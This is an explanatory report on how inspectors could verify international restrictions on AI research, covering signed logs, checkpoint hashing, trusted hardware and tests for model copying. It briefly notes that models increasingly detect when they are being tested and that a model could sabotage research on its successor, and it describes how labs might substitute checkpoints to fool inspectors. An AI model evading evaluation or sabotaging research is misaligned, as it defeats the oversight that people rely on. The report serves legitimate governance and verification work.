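# Judging AI research by the models and code it produces

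## Logs, models and code: what an inspector can examine

An AI research restriction is a rule that forbids some kinds of work on AI methods, usually as part of an international agreement to slow or halt the development of more capable systems. So far such agreements exist only as drafts and proposals. Any party to one would want to know that the others were complying. A technical body called a verifier, staffed by inspectors, would check this. Inspectors can read logs of what ran and when, or they can examine the models the work produced, the code that trained them, and how well the models perform.

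The models discussed here are large neural networks. In practice, a model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input, such as a question or a piece of software, to produce an output. Training sets the weights. A program shows the model an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times on specialised chips. Most training takes place in a long first phase on general text, called pre-training. Shorter rounds of post-training then teach the model to follow instructions, write code or use tools. Distillation is a shortcut in which a new model trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model and acquires part of its ability with less computation.

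### Why restrict research as well as chips

Chips are the natural place to start a slowdown because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a cap on chips or training computation would leave a gap, because progress also depends on data and algorithms, which would keep improving under the cap. If researchers found a training method that reached the same result with half the computation, a laboratory already at the cap could build a model that would previously have needed twice the cap, without acquiring more chips.

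Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works from a draft international agreement and uses "restricted research" to mean whatever the agreement bans. He deliberately leaves the exact scope of the ban open. The main candidate is work that advances frontier AI capabilities, but he also includes research that would undermine verification of the agreement, such as methods for spreading one training run over scattered computers.

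Counting chips is also a poor way to detect the research as it happens. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of those innovations needed less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips supply, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier eventually has to test them in a large run, which is easier to detect.

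People in the industry also want better tools for this. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. They did not endorse any particular ban.

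All of this applies to laboratories that the verifier knows about. In Scher's scheme, organisations likely to be capable of restricted research would become "declared labs" by identifying themselves and accepting monitoring. Inspectors can't examine a model they don't know exists, so these methods don't cover secret data centres, which Scher ranks as the hardest problem of all.

### Research by agents

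An AI agent is a model running inside software that lets it execute commands, edit files and call other programs, often for hours. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a research project that agents carried out almost from start to finish. People chose the problem, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rule. The agents then proposed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and repeated the process.

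Scores ran from what the weak supervisor could do alone to what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computation, or about $22 an hour. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it is weak evidence that agents outdo researchers in general. The division of labour matters more to a verifier than the score does, because people supplied a goal at the start and machines did everything between the goal and the result.

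In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a report on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

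The 26% figure is the least certain of these numbers. Anthropic worked it out from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risks. The number of agents and the share of code written by Claude are simpler measures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines Anthropic merged into its codebase.

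The volume of logs is also a problem for an inspector. Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, Mint reports. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two per thousand, which would put the weekly total between 50 and 100 million transcripts. About 50 cases a week reach a person. Anthropic built these systems to catch agents that do something dangerous. A verifier would instead have to sort the same volume of activity by whether the research was permitted, and would need AI to do nearly all of the sorting.

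### What a signed log can prove

AI companies already keep constant logs of experiments and submitted jobs to track computation and archive their progress, as Choussat and Khoja (2026) point out in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. The two researchers, both at the Center for AI Safety, propose giving foreign inspectors read-only access to those logs, along with company communications and code, and placing inspectors on site.

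An inspector from a rival country would first want assurance that nobody had altered the log, which cryptography can provide. For every event, the system records the time, the agent, the command and a hash of each file involved. A hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, and changing one character of the file changes the string. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, linking the entries in a chain that the system signs with a secret key. If the verifier regularly receives the newest hash, the lab cannot later rewrite an old entry without causing a mismatch. This signed log protects the entries it contains, but it omits any job run on a machine outside the logging system.

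Now take an actual job. With each new release, Anthropic hands the model a short program that trains a small AI model and sets it the task of speeding that program up. The faster version still has to pass the tests that the original passed. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold, on a task where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to get to fourfold. (Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how much slack the starting code has, and that it isn't a forecast of savings in real training.)

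From a complete signed log of one such session, an inspector could establish which model did the work, when it started, every edit it made, every timing, and the final code. The log might not show what the job was for, because the commands, files and timings could be identical for three different purposes. Anthropic runs the job to test the new model. Another laboratory could run the same commands to reduce the cost of retraining that an agreement allows. A third could run them to find faster training methods for its next frontier model, which is close to the centre of what a research restriction would forbid. The three cases differ partly in intention and partly in what happens next, such as whether the rewritten code is used to train a larger model.

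Agents leave more text than a list of commands. The log may include the prompt that started the job, and that prompt may include the reason for the work. But a lab with something to hide can write an innocent-looking prompt. Agents also now delegate hours of work to other agents, and if an agent is told only to make some code faster, its log won't show the larger purpose.

Choussat and Khoja would have an answer to this, since their inspectors could also question employees and read the company's messages. While a person still supervises the work, someone at the company presumably knows what it is for. To restrict automated research, they suggest starting with the jobs that use the most computation and checking whether those serve capabilities research. This is a sensible way to prioritize and would catch large validation runs, but many of the small experiments that Scher describes would fall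 below any practical cut-off.

### Checkpoints, code and measured capability

Research also leaves behind artifacts, which an inspector can examine afterwards without interpreting each step that led to them. The most important here are logs, models and code.

A checkpoint is a set of files containing a copy of a model's weights at one moment in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary disk. Engineers normally save checkpoints at intervals during a training run in case a machine fails, and customers use the last one, saved after post-training. The lab stores all the checkpoints itself and can delete the intermediate ones. Anyone can have a copy of the final version if the lab publishes the weights, but otherwise the verifier sees only what the lab hands over.

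Training code is the text of the programs that define the model, feed it data and adjust its weights, together with the settings for a particular run. Most labs would keep it in a repository, which stores every earlier version along with the date and author of each change, but some code never reaches it. Anthropic separates the code it merges for production from scripts and experimental code, and research largely uses the latter. An inspector who asked only for the production repository would therefore miss much of the experimental work. Scher suggests that an agreement could require labs to keep a cryptographically signed ledger of their code for later audit, which would at least establish what the code was on a given day.

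The third artifact, measured capability, is the result of running a checkpoint on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, gives the model a real codebase and a real bug report, and the model passes if its fix satisfies the project's own tests. The run produces a file of answers and scores, held by whoever ran the test. Someone else can repeat the test as long as the checkpoint exists, which is an advantage capability scores have over most log entries.

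The lab usually holds those scores for unreleased models, and outsiders see them by invitation. When the non-profit evaluator METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for models it had not released, according to a statement by one of the company's co-founders reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An agreement would have to require that kind of access and specify who else may see the results.

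### An invented case

In a simple, invented case, an agreement bans research that advances frontier capabilities but lets a declared lab retrain an existing model for maintenance, for instance to update its knowledge. One such lab declares that it will retrain a model using twice the computation of the original training run and no new methods. The new model scores 8 points higher than the old one on a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Did restricted research take place?

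Some of the 8 points should come from the extra computation, because more computation generally makes a better model. Any remainder could have several sources. The lab may have used cleaner data, or distilled a stronger model into this one. The test conditions may have suited the new model better than the old. Or somebody, possibly an agent on a routine job like the speedup task, may have found a better training method that went into the run undeclared. Which of these would break the agreement depends on its wording.

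The signed log would contain a large training job, which the agreement permits, and perhaps millions of smaller ones. Scher thinks an unexplained gain like the 8 points is only a reason for inspectors to look further, partly because the field has no strong basis for predicting how the inputs to training turn into capability, and partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

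## Which research rules a finished model can show to be broken

Whether those 8 extra points show that the lab broke the agreement depends on what the agreement forbids. If it caps capability and the new model scores above the cap, the score is enough to show a violation, regardless of how the lab achieved it. If it forbids new training methods, the score is only weak evidence, and the inspector will want to read the training code. If it forbids using the newest models for research, neither the score nor the code is likely to help much, because a lab that broke the rule could end up with exactly the same model and code as a lab that kept it.

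Recent proposals include all of these rules. They also include bans on certain research whether or not it succeeds, and rules about how a lab divides up its computing power. This is roughly what each artifact can contribute:

| Rule | Checkpoint | Training code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on capability | Lets inspectors run the test themselves | Adds little | Above the ceiling, it is the breach |
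| Ban on new training methods | Reveals the model's structure, but little about how the lab trained it | Can contain the forbidden method | Gives a reason to look |
| Ban on conducting certain research | Usually nothing, if the research failed | May preserve an abandoned experiment | Nothing, if the research failed |
| Limit on which models may do research | Helps to date the start of a waiting period | May name the model that made a change, if the lab recorded it | Helps decide which models the rule covers |
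| Required split of computing power | Gives a rough size for one training run | Shows what the lab did with computing power set aside for published work | Suggests whether the split needs changing |

### A ceiling on capability

In Scher's example, an agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below some threshold on benchmarks of AI research and development. The aim is to stop anyone from building a model that could automate restricted research.

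The benchmark half is easy to apply when a model scores above the threshold, because the lab has then broken the rule whether the ability came from a new algorithm, better data or luck. A score below the threshold is much weaker evidence and can't prove that the lab complied. Scher expects evaluators to try to draw out a model's full ability, including by training it further, but nobody can currently put an upper bound on what a model can do.

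The 5% limit in the same example is a different sort of rule because it concerns an input, the training data. Labs measure training data in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the limit would allow 500 billion tokens of code. An inspector could classify the data and count the code tokens, but the count would only describe the dataset that the lab handed over. Scher points to proposed methods for verifying that a lab trained a particular model on particular data, but says they need more research before anyone could use them. Strong coding scores might make an inspector doubt a lab's claim to have stayed under 5%, but they wouldn't establish the real figure.

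A more recent proposal would put the ceiling on a more basic measure than benchmark scores. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity. They would measure it on a text that the model did not see in training. At each token, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over the text, so a lower number means better prediction.

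OpenAI measured its own models on a fixed sample of company code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began consistently solving long-standing open mathematics problems at around 0.76. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a value that none of them will pass until they can monitor AI behaviour better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he has not said what the first limit should be or when it might start.

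This would work as a common ceiling only if the number were comparable across labs, and it isn't yet. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's software splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average per token. Suppose two labs' models predict a passage equally well, with −log *p* values adding up to 90 for each. If one lab's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 120, the first model scores 0.90 and the second 0.75. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two scores is about as large as the gap between GPT-4 and the models at 0.76. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this particular problem.

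A harder problem is that perplexity measures only pre-training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. A perplexity ceiling set just beyond GPT-4 would have missed most of that progress. Pachocki does say "perplexity and other measurements", but the other measurements would have to capture much of what perplexity misses. The inspector would also need the checkpoint from the end of pre-training, which the lab may not have kept.

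### New training methods

The draft agreement that Scher builds on is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It limits the size of training runs and the methods used in them, but not how capable a model can be. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement would forbid another training run of that size.

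Within the monitored range, inspectors would check that labs used only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist. Under the draft, any novel method counts as evidence of restricted research.

Without the whitelist, better algorithms would soon make the size limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP runs in a little more than four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress.

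For this kind of rule, training code is the best artifact. If the code for a run contains a method that isn't on the list, the lab has broken the whitelist rule, and it doesn't matter whether the model turned out any better. The checkpoint is less useful. Its files reveal the model's structure, such as the number of layers and how they connect, so an unfamiliar component might stand out. But two labs can use the same structure and train it in quite different ways, and the final weights won't plainly show which procedure produced them. (A checkpoint from the middle of a run often also contains the running totals that the training program needs in order to resume, which would reveal more.)

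Scher describes a violator whom a review of methods could catch. A group develops a new algorithm on a small secret cluster and then wants to train a large model. The largest data centres are the most likely to be monitored, so the group has to bring its algorithm and code into a monitored run. If the group also has a large secret data centre, it can train the model there without review.

With a whitelist, the inspector also doesn't have to establish when a method was developed. A method found in a lab's code could be years old and never published. That might be a good defence under a rule against doing the research, but it is no defence under a rule against using unlisted methods.

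### Research that produces nothing

Suppose agents at a declared lab spend a month testing forty ideas for faster training, and none of the ideas works. The lab's next model is no better than it would have been, and every training run that an inspector reviews uses approved methods. If the agreement bans conducting such research, the lab has broken it forty times, but its finished model contains no sign of this.

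A failed experiment may still leave behind scripts, small experimental checkpoints or an abandoned branch in the code repository, and any of these could prove that the research took place. But a lab has little reason to keep them if the experiment was also illegal, so finding none proves very little.

Scher and colleagues therefore plan to verify this part of their agreement mostly through people, using interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. That argument gets weaker as AI agents take over the work. In a later paper, Scher acknowledges that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but adds that close surveillance of machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

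A ban on conduct is easier to check if labs must register their plans for permitted research in advance. Scher proposes this for research that an agreement allows but monitors. The artifact then becomes useful again because inspectors can compare it with the registered plans. They still have to find an unregistered experiment, but once they do, they can report a breach even if nobody can agree on what the experiment was for.

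A ban can also work without much detection. Scher guesses that making this research illegal would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, since most companies and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. Even if it is right, those who continued would presumably be the most willing to delete their files.

### A waiting period for new models

Some recent proposals restrict which models may do AI research, rather than the research itself. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their own successors without people. He announced that, as a first experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models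 more capable. For legislation, he suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider a much longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier*. They work at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI. One of their options for US regulation would let companies use a model for AI research and development only if it finished training some months earlier. Their best guess for the delay is nine months. Besides slowing progress, this would delay the point at which a model able to sabotage research could shape its successor.

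Suppose a lab finishes training Model A on 1 March and Model B in July. Under the 14-day rule, A may start working on B's capabilities in the middle of March, while under the nine-month rule it may not work on B at all. If an agent running A rewrites part of a training program on 5 March, and the lab later uses that program to train B, this breaks either rule.

The inspector has B's checkpoint, training code and scores, but none of them shows the breach. If an older model or a person had written the same lines of code, the same training run would have produced the same B, so no test of B can show that A wrote those lines on 5 March. The repository might record who changed the code and when, but those entries are a small log of use, and the lab writes them.

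Distillation is a partial exception. If B trained on text that A generated, some trace of A might survive in B or in the stored training data. Even then, the inspector would have to show that A generated the text during the waiting period, because the 14-day rule would allow the same text if it came from 20 March.

So checking this rule requires records of how A was used. The lab has to register the date A finished training. Depositing a hash of the final checkpoint with the verifier would make that date harder to change later. The check also requires a complete list of the jobs that called A during the wait. Capability scores only help decide whether A is enough of an advance for the rule to apply.

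Usage records may not show what each call was for. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety from its 14 days. The log would therefore contain plenty of legitimate calls to A, and an inspector would have to decide which calls were really capabilities research. The speedup job from the previous section would be just as ambiguous. A complete ban on using A inside the lab would be far easier to check, since a single call would break it, but it would also stop the lab from testing its new model for dangerous behaviour.

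Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software developer's blog, criticizes Amodei's essay for not saying that anyone will check the 14 days, log which jobs used the new model or publish the log. Anthropic also draws the line between safety and capabilities work itself, although the essay suggests that an outside evaluator could judge it. The company has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have the same access as employees and could in principle read the relevant records. But the labs have held back some of the promised access, partly to protect their intellectual property, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

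Scher considers making chips run only approved models, which would remove the need for some of these records. The new model would stay off the approved list until its wait was over. Enforcing this would require proof of which model each chip was running, and Scher thinks proprietary hardware and software currently make that difficult. The restriction would also cover only monitored chips, and it wouldn't distinguish one permitted use of a model from another.

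The length of the wait has also drawn criticism. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by at most 84 days, and probably by less, because older models and human researchers would keep working during the waits. With Amodei's 60 to 90 days, the maximum delay would be 360 to 540 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and says that Anthropic may lengthen the period.

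A longer wait might also be slightly easier to verify. Nobody could tell from a lab's release dates whether it had skipped a two-week wait. But if a rule required the lab to keep every new model out of capabilities research for nine months, and its progress didn't slow at all, an inspector would have a reason to ask for the logs.

### A required split of computing power

Lifland and colleagues offer another option that doesn't require knowing which model did what. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for transparent safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including research to make models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check these shares.

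These auditors can learn a little from a finished model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, if the model uses all its weights on every token. A model with 200 billion weights, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If 5% of the lab's chips could have supplied only 10²⁴ FLOP in the time available, something is wrong. But the auditors can get only the number of weights from the checkpoint. They need the lab's records for the number of tokens, and the estimate leaves out every failed run and small experiment. Records of what the chips were doing are much better evidence of whether the lab followed this rule.

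The company would have to publish all the code and outputs from the 25% safety share, with limited exceptions. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, which is often hard. The company could still use the share for capabilities research, but it would be giving the results to its competitors, and outsiders could notice a blatant case by reading the code.

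Capability scores are used afterwards to check whether the policy works. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure frontier models with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably including some private benchmarks that labs can't train for, and to adjust the required shares in response. If models under the policy kept gaining 8 points when regulators had expected 3, the government could raise the customer share from 70% to 72%, cutting the remaining share from 5% to 3%, without accusing any lab of cheating. The government would need scores for the models that labs use internally as well as the ones they release, so the proposal would let outside evaluators test both.

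## Establishing that a checkpoint is genuine and where it came from

Testing a model only helps if the inspector has the right one. A lab with something to hide could hand over an older, weaker checkpoint, and its low scores would look like compliance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditing cloud AI services, points out that behavioural tests can't establish that a model is the expected checkpoint.

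An inspector would want to know that the new checkpoint is the one the lab trained and uses before asking where the 8 extra points in the invented case came from. Knowing whether the model began as a copy of a stronger one would also help, since that could explain the gain without any new research.

### Fixing a checkpoint with a hash

A hash, a short string computed from a file, can tie the lab to one version of that file. When the training program saves a checkpoint, it computes the hash, and the lab immediately sends it to the verifier. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, because nobody can practically reconstruct the file from it. Months later, an inspector can hash whatever file the lab presents and check that the two hashes match.

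Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, suggested something similar for military systems such as drones, where inspectors would keep a hash of the approved software and use it later to check that nobody had altered the code. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype for AI training. An engineer submits a job to a platform, which trains the model and produces a signed document containing hashes of the files involved. Anyone who later receives the model can upload it with the document to check whether it is the same file. The prototype handles only simple classification and regression tasks, so it is far from a frontier training run.

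A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the lab sent the hash, but it doesn't show that the file was genuine then, because the lab could have swapped the checkpoint before hashing it. One way to close this gap is not to rely on the lab for the hash. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Shavit in which the chip's built-in software periodically copies the weights during training, hashes them, and sends the hash to a server that the verifier trusts.

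A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Labs often convert a finished model to a more compact number format before serving it to customers, which changes the file completely but leaves the model's behaviour almost the same. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers also often modify a model after outside testers see it and before releasing it. They suggest a signed version history, which could show that one model is a slightly modified version of another. Making such a history trustworthy requires securing all the hardware and software that produces it, which nobody has fully done yet.

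### Drawing checkpoints at random

A long training run can leave hundreds of checkpoints, and testing every one would be slow. The lab can instead commit to the hashes of all of them and let the inspector choose a sample to test. To keep the commitment short, the lab can build a Merkle tree by hashing the hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one string is left. Changing any checkpoint would change that string.

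The lab has to commit before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could put the genuine files back wherever it knew the inspector would look. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced AI training, randomly selects which stretches of training to verify only after the company doing the training has finished the job and posted its commitments.

Suppose the list contains *N* checkpoints, *k* of them are substitutes, and the inspector draws *n*. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The chance of drawing at least one substitute is:

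detection = 1 − C(*N*−*k*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*)

The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no substitutes. With 200 checkpoints, 4 of them substituted and 30 inspected, most of the terms cancel:

1 − (170 × 169 × 168 × 167)/(200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.48

If a lab has replaced 4 of the 200 checkpoints on its list, an inspector who picks 30 at random has about a 48% chance of drawing at least one substitute. Raising that chance to 95% would take 105 checkpoints, more than half the list. If the lab had replaced only one checkpoint, the chance with 30 would be 15%. If the substitutes stay on the list across repeated visits, four separate draws of 30 would include at least one of the 4 about 93% of the time.

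An inspector who draws a substitute may still fail to recognise it. Its hash will match if the lab hashed the substitute in the first place. Consecutive checkpoints from one run should have similar weights, so a file from elsewhere may stand out from its neighbours. If inspectors recognise only half the substitutes they examine, the 48% chance of detection falls to about 27%. Proving that the declared training run produced a given checkpoint is a separate problem, which also requires the lab's code and data.

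An inspector who cares about the model that customers or the lab's own agents use should always check the final version and sample only the others.

### Testing a model without seeing it

A lab will be reluctant to give its most valuable file to inspectors from a rival country, and the inspectors won't want to give the lab their test questions, because the lab could train the model on them. The usual proposal is to run the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter its contents. The chip contains a secret key, which it uses to sign statements about what it has run.

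The lab and the verifier first read and approve the test program. The lab then supplies its encrypted weights and the verifier its encrypted questions, which the hardware decrypts only for the approved program. Before the test starts, the hardware hashes the weights it has loaded and signs a statement containing the hash. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the statement also includes a nonce, a number used only once. If the verifier picks a new nonce each time, the lab can't pass off an old statement as a new one. The verifier compares the signed hash with the one the lab deposited when it saved the checkpoint. If they match, the program runs the questions and returns a signed result.

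The same comparison can check whether the tested model is the one in everyday use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an agreement could also require deployed models to run in these environments, so that an inspector could compare the hash from the test with the hash from deployment. This would catch a lab that kept one model for inspectors and used another for its work, as long as the second model ran on monitored hardware.

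How well the lab's secrets are protected depends partly on how much information leaves the environment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose releasing very little, such as "pass" or "fail". A pass-or-fail result is one bit, while a two-terabyte checkpoint contains about 16 trillion bits. The approved program could also let the verifier ask questions that involve running the model, but not ones that read individual weights. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the lab might still want to see the questions in advance, which would make cheating easier.

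The UK AI Security Institute has already tried this in a small pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs safety benchmarks in trusted hardware in much the same way. Its stated weakness is that everyone still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

Secrecy is also harder to maintain with better tests. A fixed set of questions is easy to approve in advance, but Scher and Thiergart point out that a good evaluation may involve training the model further or examining its internal workings, and the evaluator may need to see each result before choosing the next step. Every new step would need approval and could leak information. For such work, they favour sending human inspectors to a secure data centre that both sides trust.

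### How ready the hardware is

The published assessments vary widely, partly because they assume different opponents. *Beyond Training* (2026) asks what regulators could use to oversee AI models in operation, and notes that several cloud providers already use secure hardware in production. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that a treaty might have to cover military and intelligence uses of AI.

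| Step | Assessment |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection of data centres | Deployable now, according to Ansari |
| Showing which model produced an answer, with commercial secure hardware | Near-term, according to *Beyond Training* |
| Showing that the tested model is the one trained and deployed | Medium feasibility, one to four years away in 2024, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure hardware on AI chips that is good enough for governance | Still requires research and development, according to Ansari |
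| Hashed copies of the weights, made by the chips during training | Still requires research and development, according to Ansari |
| A full system for checking rules on data-centre computation | Not possible today, but possible after five years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues |

Even the near-term rating depends on AI companies building the existing components into their products. *Beyond Training* found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents any such feature for running its models.

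Checkpoint size is another obstacle. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart reported that the secure mode on Nvidia's H100 worked with only one chip at a time. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte checkpoint would need at least 25 of them. Ansari still listed the one-chip limit in April 2026, but cited an older report for it. Ansari added that Nvidia had said it would support multiple chips in a later generation.

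The most serious problem is that the lab or its government has the chips in its own building. Chip makers designed these features mainly to protect cloud customers from each other or from the cloud company. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could sign false statements with it. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of Scher and Thiergart's report, still expects minimal versions of secure evaluation soon but doubts that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

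Ansari thinks verifiers should aim for a chip that shows when someone has tampered with it, which is a more modest goal than a chip nobody can break into. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on detecting tampering with equipment, and the same standard could work here. A chip with a broken seal would be a reason to investigate even if the inspector never learned what the lab had done to it.

Another option is to avoid the lab's chips altogether. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the verifier supplies and secures while the lab controls everything that leaves the room. The lab's staff would supervise the operators, check what they took out, and block radio signals if necessary. Harack and colleagues also want a data centre that both sides have checked. The inspector could compute the hash there on a machine they already trusted, but would still need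 evidence that the lab uses the same file elsewhere.

In principle, a cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without anyone having to trust the hardware it ran on. But Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that this takes hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. At 300 seconds each, a benchmark of 1,000 questions would take about three and a half days, and frontier models are far larger. They propose a faster method that uses a version of random sampling. The lab commits to every intermediate number in the computation, then reveals a few randomly chosen chains of them, from the output back to the input.

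If an agreement started tomorrow, hashing and on-site inspectors would be the realistic option. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors watch the lab's own researchers run the tests. This is clearly better than accepting self-reported scores, although it exposes more of the lab's secrets than a good TEE would.

### Whether one model started as a copy of another

Suppose all of this works, and the inspector is confident that the new checkpoint in the invented case is genuine. The lab says it trained the model from scratch, but it might instead have fine-tuned a stronger model, that is, trained it a little further. Most of the 8 points would then come from that stronger model.

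This is an old problem for rules based on computation. Ansari cites an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos of ways to get around limits on the size of a training run, several of which reuse an existing model. A lab can fine-tune a strong model, distil it into a new one, or enlarge a model it trained earlier. In each case the latest training run looks too small to explain the result, because much of the work happened earlier or elsewhere.

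Weights can reveal copying because training starts from random numbers. Each layer of a network contains many hidden units, small components with their own weights, and chance largely determines which unit does which job. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in another that was trained separately, but the two will usually be similar if one model started as a copy of the other, even after a good deal of further training.

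*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. A program pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the original order. With five units, two unrelated models would match perfectly once in 120 tries on average. Real layers have thousands of units, so a close match by chance is extremely unlikely. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated. An inspector who acted only on p-values below one in a million would wrongly flag about one in a million unrelated pairs.

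Zhu and colleagues tried several versions of their test on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. Twelve were fine-tuned from Llama 2 and nine had independent origins. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all of them. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2's weights and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as in Llama 2's original training. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derived from Llama 2.

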